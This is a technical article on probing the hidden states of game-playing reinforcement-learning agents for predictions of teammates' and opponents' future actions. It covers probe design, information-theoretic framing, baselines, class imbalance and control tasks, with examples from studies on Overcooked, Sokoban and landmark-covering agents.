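# Probing game-playing agents for representations of teammates' and opponents' future actions

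## What the question is and which agents it is asked of

When an agent learns a game by playing with others, its neural network's internal activity may come to contain a prediction of what they will do next. Researchers look for such predictions with probes, which are small models, fitted after the agent has finished learning, that try to infer one chosen fact from the recorded activity. Researchers developed probing in the study of language and image networks. Work on games with several learning agents is more recent, and there is so little of it that Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability research in that area "anecdotal" in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The same question arises in self-driving, where *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies probes to a driving network's predictions about surrounding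 vehicles.

In a small example from the blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, two agents start in a shared zone at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid. Above them, left, centre and right corridors each lead to a goal. At the start of every episode, each agent receives its own goal but not the other's. Agents that enter the same bottleneck at the same time collide and incur a penalty, so the pair does well only by taking different corridors. Agent A can see agent B move, and B's first few steps are some evidence of where B is heading.

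Does the network that controls A contain a prediction of B's corridor, and does A act on that prediction? We can't answer either question from good play alone, because A could avoid many collisions with a rule like "stop when something is in the next square", which needs no forecast. The two answers can also differ. In this experiment, a probe read B's corridor from A's activations, but editing those activations largely failed to redirect A.

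### Agents, policies and memory

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights by trial and error so that its actions bring more reward. In a game with several agents, each agent receives an observation at every step, all of them choose actions at the same time, and the game then moves to a new state and gives out rewards. The game is cooperative if all agents share a single reward and competitive if their rewards are opposed. An agent's co-players are all the other agents in the game, whether teammates or opponents.

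Usually no agent observes the whole state. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the standard cooperative model, in which an agent may use only its own history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy, π(action | history), maps that history to a probability for each action. Amato warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do well when the latest observation already contains the relevant information.

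All agents move at once, so A cannot see B's move before choosing its own. A's best response, the action that does best against what B does, therefore depends on something A has to anticipate. This is the main reason to expect A to contain a prediction of B's move, but it does not guarantee one. If B took the left corridor in every training episode, training could encode "avoid the left" in A's weights, and A's activations would not have to vary with B.

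The activations inside the policy network at one moment are its hidden state, h. In a feedforward network h depends on the current observation o alone. A recurrent network feeds its own previous hidden state back in,

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t),

so that traces of earlier observations survive. Suppose that observations show positions only, and that B stands in the open zone one square left of the middle. A feedforward A produces the same h whether B has been drifting left for three steps or has just come back from the far left. A recurrent A can produce a different h for each. In both kinds of network h comes entirely from what A has observed, so it cannot contain evidence about B's goal that the observations lacked. What training adds is the conversion: weights shaped by thousands of episodes with B can turn a track of positions into something close to "probably left". That is why probing studies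 need baselines, comparison predictors that a probe on h has to beat. One such baseline is the same probe fitted to the raw observation.

### Self-play and the critic

In self-play, an agent trains with or against copies of itself. This provides co-players of matching skill throughout training, but it complicates the search for predictions of their actions. Agents that learn together adapt to each other's habits (co-adaptation) and may then do poorly with unfamiliar co-players. Cross-play reveals this problem by evaluating agents from separate training runs together.

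A different problem arises when A and B share weights, because the features A uses to choose its next move are also the features B uses to choose its own. A probe meant to find A's model of B may then pick up A's own decision process instead. The corridor agents shared weights, and *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* acknowledges this as a massive confound.

Many training algorithms also use a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm compares that estimate with what happened and makes the chosen action more or less likely. The critic is used only during training, so it can take inputs that the acting network never gets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the acting network draws its action from π_i(· | o_i), where o_i is its local observation. The critic computes Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) or V(s), where s is the full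 state of the game and a_1 to a_N are the actions of all N agents.

The probed hidden state therefore has to come from the acting network. A critic that takes every agent's actions as input contains the co-player's action because it was given that action, so decoding it from the critic would not show that the agent predicts it.

### A linear probe in one line

To build a probe, a researcher first freezes the agent, so that its weights no longer change, and lets it play. At each step the researcher saves the hidden state h together with a label, the decoding target. In the corridor case the label is the corridor that B ends up taking. The number of steps between the saved hidden state and the event that the label describes is the horizon. The probe then computes

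class scores = W h + b,

where W has one row of weights per class and b one offset per class. Take an invented hidden state of only two numbers, h = (2, −1). Let the rows of W for left, centre and right be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and let b = (0, 0.5, 0). The scores come out as 2, −0.5 and −2, which the usual conversion into probabilities turns into about 91% left, 7% centre and 2% right.

Researchers fit the probe by choosing W and b so that the true label gets a high probability on the recorded play, then test it on episodes not used for fitting. They keep probes small because a large one could compute the forecast itself from raw information in h. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes with as few as 160 weights on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

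### Three claims that people run together

Suppose that a probe on A's hidden state names B's corridor correctly in most unseen episodes. A reader could take that result to support any of these statements:

- B's corridor is decodable from A's hidden state.
- A's network computed it as a prediction of B.
- A's action depends on it.

The test score shows only whether the probe can decode the information. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, uses "recovers the state" to mean only that a linear probe can recover it from the policy's features. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

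The claim that A's network predicts B's corridor is stronger, and a probe could succeed for simpler reasons. A's hidden state contains B's current position because A observes it, and if B is already standing at the mouth of the left corridor, the label is easy to guess. A probe could also infer B's route from A's intended route if A has learned to go left only when B leaves the left free. Such shortcuts can pass an ordinary test. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a robot-control example in which a probe always outputs the coordinate of a red mug, because the mug was the only target object in its training data. The paper calls success on familiar data "weak decodability" and uses "strong decodability" for a probe that still reads the right value, without refitting, after the inputs are changed. An equivalent test here would replace B with an agent that has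 different habits and check whether the same probe correctly reads the new agent's corridor.

Errors also help distinguish a prediction of B's next move from a record of B's current position. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three criteria from the philosopher Harding for calling activations a representation: they carry information about a property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Only a prediction can be wrong about what B will do, because a record of where B stands now is not about the future. If B walks toward the left corridor and turns away at the last moment, a hidden state that contains a prediction should still encode "left" just before the turn.

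The probe's score cannot show whether the information the probe reads from A's activations causally affects A's action. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the probing procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the network and its score does not take the network's own task into account. The activations may hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

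The clearest evidence of how wide the gap can be comes from language models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the direction read by a truthfulness probe into separate features. Removing the features that the probe shared with the model's own computation flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equally large set that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects, where some middle-layer activations influence the answer even though a linear probe reads the count from them only weakly. Poor probe accuracy therefore does not show that an agent ignores its co-player. Neither result comes from a game, so they are warnings about the method and not evidence about any particular agent.

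The remedy is to intervene on the hidden state during play, for example by changing it from "B goes left" to "B goes right", and check whether A's action changes as it should. Any large enough change to the hidden state will disturb a network, so *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares the effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction. Bush and colleagues similarly probed their Sokoban agent for its future moves, examined how the decoded plan formed and changed, and then edited the plan to steer the agent. But Sokoban has one player, so they decoded only the agent's own future moves.

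### Emergent and built-in prediction

How to interpret a probe's result depends heavily on the agent's training objective. Some agents are rewarded only for playing well. If a probe finds a prediction of the co-player's actions in such an agent, the prediction is emergent, meaning it arose because it helped the agent play well or as a by-product of something that did.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied this kind of agent in the cooking game Overcooked. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. Linear probes recovered the partner's speeds from the agent's hidden state. They did no better than chance at the start of an episode but became more accurate as it went on. When the researchers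 removed the agent's ability to assign jobs, the probes did markedly worse, even compared with probes on agents that had trained with a single partner. That fits the argument from best responses, since a partner's speed is worth tracking mainly for an agent that can act on it. However, the probes decoded only speed, a lasting trait of the partner, and not the partner's next action. The team left experiments that transplant hidden states between episodes to future work.

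Other networks have prediction built in. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains separate encoders to predict the opponent's next action, its current observation and the future state of the game, and passes the results to the policy. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds a supervised module for the partner's state and keeps it separate from the recurrent network that picks actions, on the grounds that the recurrent network can summarise the history only implicitly. Finding predictions in such modules is unsurprising because they were designed to contain them. Researchers still need to test how accurate the predictions are and whether the policy uses them.

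Success with a built-in predictor is not evidence that ordinary agents predict their co-players. But a network trained directly on the prediction task gives an estimate of how well the co-player's actions can be predicted from the available observations, and a probe's score is easier to interpret when compared with this estimated ceiling. Belinkov lists such dedicated models among the standard points of comparison.

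### The four settings

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams have five minutes to capture each other's flags on a randomly generated map. Each agent used its own first-person pixels and the game points, and had a recurrent network with an added memory. The agents learned in a population of 30 different agents rather than through plain self-play.

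*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trains agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical space with boxes and ramps that they can move and lock. One to three hiders earn reward while all of them are out of the seekers' sight, and one to three seekers earn the opposite. The agents share policy weights and train by self-play. An agent's policy receives data on other agents and objects only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, while the critic receives the full state.

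Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who share one score and can see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. Each hint about cards uses a token from a small supply, so players have to convey more with a hint than its literal meaning, and what it conveys depends on how the partner will interpret it.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network designed and trained to predict what other agents in small gridworlds will do, such as their next step or the objects they will pick up. ToMnet only observes these agents and makes no moves of its own that its predictions could guide.

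## Choosing what the probe should predict

The same recording of agent A in the corridor game could be labeled with B's next step, the corridor where B ends up, the goal B received at the start, or B's habit of giving way. Only some of these labels concern what B will do, though a good score on any of them can look like evidence that A anticipates its partner.

| Decoding target | Example from the corridor game | Is it a future action of B? |
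|---|---|---|
| Next action | The step B takes at the same moment as A | Yes |
| Action k steps ahead | The step B takes five moves later | Yes |
| Destination | The corridor B ends up taking | Yes, many actions summed up in one label |
| Event | B enters the left corridor within five steps | Yes, if B's actions settle it |
| Goal | The goal B received at the start | No |
| Type | B's speed, skill or habit of giving way | No |
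| Belief or private information | Where B expects A to go | No |

An agent could combine a co-player's goal, type and beliefs with the state of the game to predict the co-player's action, but decoding them from the agent does not show that it makes this prediction. A co-player's goal is also easy to confuse with its destination because the two are usually the same. They differ when player B heads for the left goal, finds player A in the way and settles for the centre corridor. The correct labels for that episode are "left" for the goal and "centre" for the destination.

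In the Overcooked experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained probes to predict the partner's cooldown, the number of steps between its consecutive actions on a given job. Knowing the cooldown narrows down when the partner can act, but not which way it will move. They gave the probes an average of all hidden states up to step t. Averaging suits a lasting trait, but it would blur information about a target that changes from one step to the next.

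Private information is also a fact about the present. *SkyNet* (2026), which describes a planning agent for games with hidden information, reports linear probes for the sum of each player's hidden cards. Probes on the best version of the agent reached an R² of 0.168 for the opponent's cards and 0.076 for the agent's own, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Those scores are low even though that version had extra training objectives that encouraged it to keep such information. Even a perfect score would measure only how well the probe predicts the cards, not how well it predicts the way the opponent will play them. A belief in the strict sense is even harder to label, because B's belief may be false and the researcher has to infer it from what B has seen.

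Predicting events requires care because an event can have several causes. A collision depends as much on A's step as on B's, so a probe for collisions might succeed by decoding where A is about to go.

Even when the target is a future action, the agent may have been trained to predict it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with the extra objective of predicting the next state of the game from its recurrent state and its own chosen action. The partner's move affects the next state, so the predicted state also shows whether the partner will go up, down, left or right, or stay put. These predictions were well above chance throughout an episode, but a comparison with chance doesn't show how much a predictor could get from the players' current positions alone. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for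 Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) likewise trains each agent's hidden state to predict its teammates' future motion and rewards.

### The question as a formula

For an ordinary agent, the question is whether its hidden state carries information about the co-player's coming action beyond what the agent currently sees and what it is itself doing. Information theory expresses this as a conditional mutual information:

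I(h_t^i ; a_{t+k}^j | o_t^i, a_t^i) = H(a_{t+k}^j | o_t^i, a_t^i) − H(a_{t+k}^j | h_t^i, o_t^i, a_t^i)

Agent i is the probed agent and agent j is the co-player (A and B in the corridors). At step t, agent i has hidden state h_t^i, receives observation o_t^i, and takes action a_t^i. The target, a_{t+k}^j, is the action j takes k steps later. When k = 0, it is the action j takes at the same time as i. H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains once everything after the vertical bar is known. It is measured in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit and a certain outcome has zero.

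The formula takes the uncertainty about B's action given A's observation and action, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when A's hidden state is also given. If B is already standing at the mouth of the left corridor, the first uncertainty is close to zero, so the hidden state can reduce it very little.

### Why a probe measures accessibility

Taken literally, the formula gives a conditional mutual information of zero for any feedforward network, however well the agent anticipates B, because h depends only on the current observation. More generally, by the data processing inequality, a function of X has at most as much mutual information with Y as X has, so A's hidden state has no more information about B's next action than A's full history does. Random noise inside the network doesn't change this, unless the noise affects A's own move, in which case it also carries information about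 B's reaction to that move.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Under the mild assumption that the model BERT gives every word in every sentence a unique vector, its activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They suggested that probing might, in a certain sense, not be well-grounded, and called for a more formal definition of ease of extraction.

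Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition that fits this need. They start from encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. So they restrict the reader to a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes, and define

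H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here, f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true label Y when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum without X. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing X can increase the usable information, as decryption does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, which also violates the data processing inequality.

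A made-up hidden state shows how far total and usable information can differ. It has two units, each independently equally likely to be +1 or −1, and B goes left exactly when the units have the same sign. The state therefore contains one full bit of information about B's action. Yet the best linear probe always assigns 50% each to left and right, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. A probe that could multiply the two units would recover the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear code can contain a lot of total information but little usable information.

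The type of probe is therefore part of the claim. "B's next action is linearly decodable from A's hidden state" means that weighted sums of A's hidden activations can predict B's next action. The next layer of A's policy also begins with weighted sums, so it could use the same information. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should always use the best-performing probe, however large, because its error gives the tightest lower bound. Estimating mutual information seems the wrong goal when probing a game-playing agent, since a large probe could do the forecasting itself.

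In practice, the conditions in the formula can be implemented by comparing two probes. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the hidden state, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. In the corridor case, the baseline would be A's current observation and action.

Conditioning on the observation is better than comparing a probe on h with a separate probe on the observation. If the observation were enough to predict B's corridor in nine episodes out of ten, and h contained a signal only for the tenth, the probe on h alone would do much worse even though h holds exactly the information the observation lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case of this in the language model RoBERTa. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in its later layers, but conditioning on the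 input layer showed that only the part already available from the input faded.

A single probe's score gives a lower bound on the mutual information, but the difference between two probes' scores does not, because each probe may fall short of the best possible one by an unknown amount. Pimentel and colleagues note that the estimated difference can even be negative when the true quantity cannot.

### When the probe reads the agent's own plan

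An agent's internal computations can also reveal what that same agent will do, which is a different question. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied it in single-player Sokoban. They estimated two things from the current state S_t and action A_t, with L set to five steps:

P(A_{t+1}, …, A_{t+L} | S_t, A_t), the agent's next L actions, and

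P(g = 1 at some step from t+1 to t+L | S_t, A_t), the chance that an event g happens within L steps.

Chung and colleagues tested how much an agent's inner computations improved predictions of its actions and of an event, the agent stepping onto a square they had painted blue. One agent, MuZero, searches through simulated futures before it moves. Giving the predictor the line of play that this search had visited most, which is an explicit plan, raised the share of five-action sequences predicted entirely correctly from 40% to 87%. For two agents without an explicit plan, the hidden activations improved action prediction only moderately and did not improve event prediction, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward. The researchers could not tell whether the activations contained plans or just a more convenient version of the current state. Their predictor, built around a three-layer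 transformer, was also far larger than a linear probe.

Agent A's network produces A's action, so it must contain information about that action by the time A acts. A has to infer agent B's action, which comes from a separate network. But when the two agents coordinate, their actions are correlated, so a probe on A's network can predict B's action from the information about A's own action, even if A has no model of B.

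Take 1,000 invented episodes in which A and B each go left or right equally often, and choose different sides 90% of the time.

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 50 | 450 |
| A goes right | 450 | 50 |

A probe that detects only A's intended side and outputs the opposite predicts B's side correctly in 900 episodes. B's side has one bit of uncertainty on its own, but given A's side, the uncertainty falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A's own plan therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about B's side, even though that hidden state contains no separate model of B. The same thing can happen when agents have to agree. In a foraging task used by Zhang and colleagues, both agents must stand on the same one of two goals, so a probe could succeed by copying the agent's own destination.

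The remedy is to score the probe only among episodes where A makes the same choice. In the 500 episodes where A goes left, the own-plan probe always outputs "right". It is correct 90% of the time, but its gain is zero because a constant guess does equally well. Another invented agent has a hidden state that does contain separate evidence about B. Among the same 500 episodes, a probe on this agent correctly identifies 40 of the 50 in which B also goes left, and wrongly outputs "left" in 10 of the other 450. Its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 96%, because B goes right in 90% of these episodes, but it removes about 0.26 of the remaining 0.47 bits of uncertainty about B's choice.

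The formula uses a_t^i for A's choice, which works if the choice is a single action. In the corridor game, however, every route might begin with a step up, so grouping episodes by A's current step would not solve the problem. The episodes in each group need to share A's intended corridor instead. A researcher can estimate that corridor with a second probe trained on A's own route, or keep it fairly constant by giving A the same goal in every episode. Grouping by the corridor A finally takes is riskier, because A may have changed course in response to B. If A's goal was on the right but A ended up on the left, B was probably on the right, so a probe could use A's goal to predict where B was.

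Conditioning on A's choice can also hide a real prediction. The table would look the same if A forecast B's side correctly nine times out of ten and then took the other side, but once A's choice is fixed, there may be nothing left to decode. So a clear gain within the groups is evidence of information about B that is separate from A's plan, but a gain of zero is inconclusive. A might ignore B while B makes way, or A might base its choices directly on its forecasts of B, and distinguishing these cases requires an intervention.

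### How far ahead, and in what units

A target that rarely changes is easy to predict far ahead from its current value, so a longer horizon does not always make a result more impressive. In games with alternating turns, the horizon also determines whose action the probe predicts. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a simple probe on the chess network Leela that predicts the destination square of the third move, counting Leela's upcoming move as the first. The third move belongs to Leela's own side, so a study of whether Leela predicts its opponent would have to target the second. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that its look-ahead varies strongly with the position, which a single average score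 per horizon would hide.

Scores also depend on whether the target is a single action or a whole sequence. Chung and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. If errors at different steps were independent, their 40% accuracy would correspond to about 83% per action, and their 87% to about 97%.

Randomness in the co-player's policy limits how accurately any probe can predict its actions. If B goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, even someone with full access to B's network can be right only 70% of the time, and 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain. A probe with 68% accuracy would be close to the best possible. The limit for A may be lower still, because A does not see everything that B sees. A researcher who has B's network can use B's action probabilities as the label, so that the score doesn't depend on which action B happens to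 sample. The researcher can also make B always take its most probable action, as Chung and colleagues did with their agents, but that changes how B behaves, and A may never have trained with such a co-player.

An agent's individual steps are often more random than its destination. If B has to go three squares left and three squares up, and takes those six steps in random order, its first step is equally likely to be left or up, even though its destination is certain. Probing A for B's next step could therefore fail even if A correctly predicts where B is going.

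Bush and colleagues' study of a Sokoban agent shows how much it can matter whether probes predict actions by time step or by board square, although the actions were again the agent's own. They first trained linear probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 10,240 weights each and did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto a particular square again and, if so, from which direction. With 160 weights, these probes reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.84 for the four directions on the last layer, where 1 is perfect. Probes of the same size on the observation scored zero for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth.

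The square-by-square label covers the next visit to a square, whenever that happens, so it has no fixed horizon. It records where the agent will go but not when, and this agent seems to store its plan the same way. Bush and colleagues similarly suggest that the step-by-step probes are weak because the memory may contain several planned paths, and it is usually unclear which of them the agent will follow first. A researcher who had tried only "action in k steps" would have found almost no evidence that this agent plans.

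## Training the probe and checking it against baselines

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), an early study of partner prediction, shows each step of a probing experiment and how a score can mislead. The researchers trained three agents to cover three landmarks on a flat plane. The agents share a reward that is higher when each landmark has an agent close to it and drops with every collision, so they do best when each takes a different landmark.

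At every step, an agent receives 14 numbers: its own velocity (2), its own position (2), the positions of the landmarks relative to itself (6) and the relative positions of the other two agents (4). A feedforward network with two hidden layers of 128 units maps these numbers to an acceleration. The network has no memory and its input omits the other agents' velocities, so an agent cannot tell which way the others are moving. Training ran for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG, a multi-agent algorithm that uses critics.

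Matiisen and colleagues trained the probe to predict which landmark a partner would cover at the final step of a 25-step episode. They call this the partner's intention, but the label records where the partner ended up.

### From recorded play to a fitted probe

The team froze the agents, ran 4,000 evaluation episodes and saved the observations, the actions and the activations of both hidden layers. The main danger when recording is misaligning hidden states and actions. In a game with simultaneous moves, agent A's hidden state at step t should be paired with agent B's action at step t. If an indexing mistake pairs B's action with A's hidden state one step later, A has already seen the result of the move, so the probe decodes a past action instead of a future one. A sign of this mistake is that the probe scores almost perfectly at the shortest horizon, and a probe trained on the observations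 with the same misalignment scores just as well.

The probe's label is a partner's destination, which is known only after the episode ends and is sometimes ambiguous. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), an extended journal version of the study, therefore kept only episodes in which each partner covered exactly one landmark. This makes the labels unambiguous, but the probe's score applies only to those episodes. In the published peer review, Matiisen and colleagues say they decoded the landmark's index rather than its coordinates because the observation already contains the coordinates, so they expected those to be easier to decode.

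The team fitted a separate readout for each of the 25 steps, which shows how accuracy changes as the horizon shrinks. A single probe pooled over all steps would have mixed easy late predictions with hard early ones. But because each readout has its own weights, good scores at steps 5 and 20 do not show that the network encodes the destination in the same way at both.

Two layers and 25 steps give 50 readouts for every pair of agents. If none of them had any signal and their errors were independent, the best of the 50 would still beat chance by about three percentage points on 1,000 test episodes. Researchers should therefore choose the layer and step on one set of episodes and report the score on another.

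If a researcher splits frames at random between the training and test sets, nearly every test frame has close neighbours in the training set with the same label, because consecutive frames of an episode look almost alike and share a destination. The probe can then predict the destination by learning which episode a frame comes from. For example, with 100 recorded episodes and 128 hidden units, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels to 100 distinct points, one per episode.

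Keeping all frames of an episode on the same side of the train-test split fixes this. One can check for the mistake by giving every episode a random label, then refitting and testing the probe. Accuracy should fall to chance if whole episodes are held out, but it will stay high if the data is split by frame.

Matiisen and colleagues held out a random 25% of their episodes. Each readout used only one time step, so each episode gave it a single example, and frames from the same episode could not be in both the training and test sets. Bush and colleagues split the data for their Sokoban agent more strictly, taking the training and test episodes from separate sets of puzzles. In the Overcooked study, Mon-Williams and colleagues put 16 of the 20 random seeds for each combination of partner speeds in the training set and the other four in the test set. The test episodes were new, but the probe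 had already seen partners with the same speeds, so the score does not show whether it would work on an unfamiliar kind of partner.

**Fitting.** A regularised linear classifier minimises

average of −log p(y | h) over the training examples + λ · (sum of the squared weights in W),

where p(y | h) is the probability that the probe assigns to the true label, and λ sets the price of large weights. If λ is too small, the probe fits accidents of the training episodes and does much better on them than on the test set. If λ is too large, it does badly on both. The raw observation and the hidden state usually differ in scale and size, so each needs its own λ. Otherwise the baseline may lose only because the penalty suited it less well. The landmark readouts had 128 × 3 weights and three offsets, or 387 numbers, against about 3,000 training episodes.

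### When one answer dominates

In the first version of the landmark experiment, a readout's accuracy could wrongly suggest that agent 1 anticipated where agent 3 would go. In the episodes where each landmark had exactly one agent, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of cases, while agents 1 and 2 each took their own favourite about three quarters of the time. A readout on agent 1's hidden state could therefore predict agent 3's destination almost perfectly from the first step, but so could a readout that ignored its input and always output "landmark 3".

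Agent 3's destination has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely landmarks, so almost nothing is left to predict from any hidden state.

Plain accuracy hides this problem, while several other scores reveal it:

- Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. The constant guess is right every time agent 3 goes to landmark 3 and wrong every time it goes to landmark 1, which gives 50% over those two classes.
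- F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it names a class) with recall (how many of the class's cases it finds). Macro F1 averages this over the classes, so a class that the probe never names adds zero.
- AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Any constant output scores 0.5.

Bush and colleagues faced the same imbalance, because a Sokoban agent never returns to most squares. For the class "never", their small probe on the raw observation reached an F1 of 0.90, close to the 0.98 of the probe on the agent's last layer. But the average F1 over all five classes was only about 0.23 for the raw-observation probe, compared with about 0.85 for the last-layer probe.

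A better metric cannot make up for having so few examples. Agent 3's 1% is roughly 19 of the 4,000 episodes, and only about five of those would fall in the test set. Matiisen and colleagues therefore changed the training by shuffling the order of the agents in every episode, which changed where each partner's position appeared in an agent's observation. An agent could then no longer rely on the partner in a given slot always heading for the same landmark.

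Shuffling weakened the preferences enough to make the probing results informative, and all the decoding results below come from the shuffled agents. These are separate agents from the original three, which had strong preferences, so the results do not show what the original three had learned to represent.

### What each baseline rules out

On the shuffled agents, probes on the first hidden layer correctly predicted a partner's final landmark in 50–70% of test episodes, compared with 33% for guessing among the three landmarks. Probes on the observation and the second layer did worse, and those on the action output were close to chance. The journal version, which used four-fold cross-validation instead of a single split, reports 55–80% for the first layer.

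| Baseline | What the probe receives | If the hidden-state probe does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Nothing | The score reflects only how common each label is |
| Raw observation | What the agent sees now | The label was equally readable before the network processed anything |
| Observation history | Everything the agent has seen so far | The agent's memory may only store the past |
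| Untrained network | Activations of the same network with random weights | Training need not have contributed anything |
| Action output | The agent's own action probabilities | The agent's next move may explain the score |
| Control task | The hidden state, with random labels | The probe may be memorising |

The right baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which may be above 33%. In the journal version, readouts from the observation and even from the actions scored slightly above 33%, which the team attributes to preferences that survived the shuffling. After a reviewer called the central result "a very big claim", the team added significance tests against 33%, and nearly every readout passed. With 1,000 test episodes, an accuracy of 38% is three standard errors above a third, so a slight leftover preference can pass the test as easily as a real prediction. It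 would be more informative to compare the accuracy of the hidden-state readout with that of the constant guess and the observation readout.

Matiisen and colleagues' main result is that probes predict the partner's destination better from the agents' first layer than from the raw observation. Since the layer cannot add information to the observation, they conclude that the agents learned a transformation that makes the destination more explicit.

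**Untrained network.** To support the word "learned" in that conclusion, the study would need a comparison with an untrained network, which it does not report. Whether a partner is closer to landmark 1 or landmark 2 depends on distances, and a weighted sum of coordinates cannot compute a distance. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. Even with random weights, 128 such units provide many nonlinear functions of the 14 inputs, which a linear probe could combine into a rough comparison of distances. A probe on an untrained layer might therefore also outperform a probe on the observation. To run this baseline, a researcher would feed the recorded observations to a randomly initialised copy of the network, so that both networks process the same episodes.

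Untrained networks have been surprisingly strong baselines in language research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, while a probe on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors was 96.3% accurate.

Accuracy from the actions was near chance, which shows that an agent's next acceleration carries little information about its partners' destinations. A probe could still infer those destinations indirectly from the agent's own, which the readouts decoded more accurately. If all three agents take different landmarks, a probe that can decode the agent's own landmark can exclude it and guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right. That would explain the bottom of the 50–70% accuracy range but not the top.

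**Observation history.** The landmark agents had no memory, so the current observation was a sufficient baseline. Recurrent agents need a stricter baseline, such as a linear probe on the last several observations, concatenated.

In the Overcooked study, the baseline probe received random numbers in place of hidden states. Such a probe can learn little more than how common each partner speed is, so it makes nearly the same guess every time, and beating it does not show that the agent's memory does more than record what it saw. Probe accuracy rose during the episode even for an agent trained with only one partner, which suggests that a recurrent network picks up traces of a partner's speed without any training pressure to distinguish partners. The difference in probe accuracy between this agent and the one trained with many partners is therefore better evidence that training with many partners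 had an effect than the second agent's total accuracy.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to find out how much of a score comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They then defined

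selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes scored almost the same on real parts of speech, but the larger one could have reached its score largely by memorising words.

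In a game, a recurring arrangement of the pieces is the equivalent of a word. In the corridor game, a researcher could assign a random corridor to each combination of A's square and B's square and keep it the same in every episode. A probe that does well on those labels can memorise positions, so a high score on B's real corridor is weaker evidence about what the agent represents. The leakage check instead gives each episode its own random label, so the probe has no rule to learn that carries over to new episodes.

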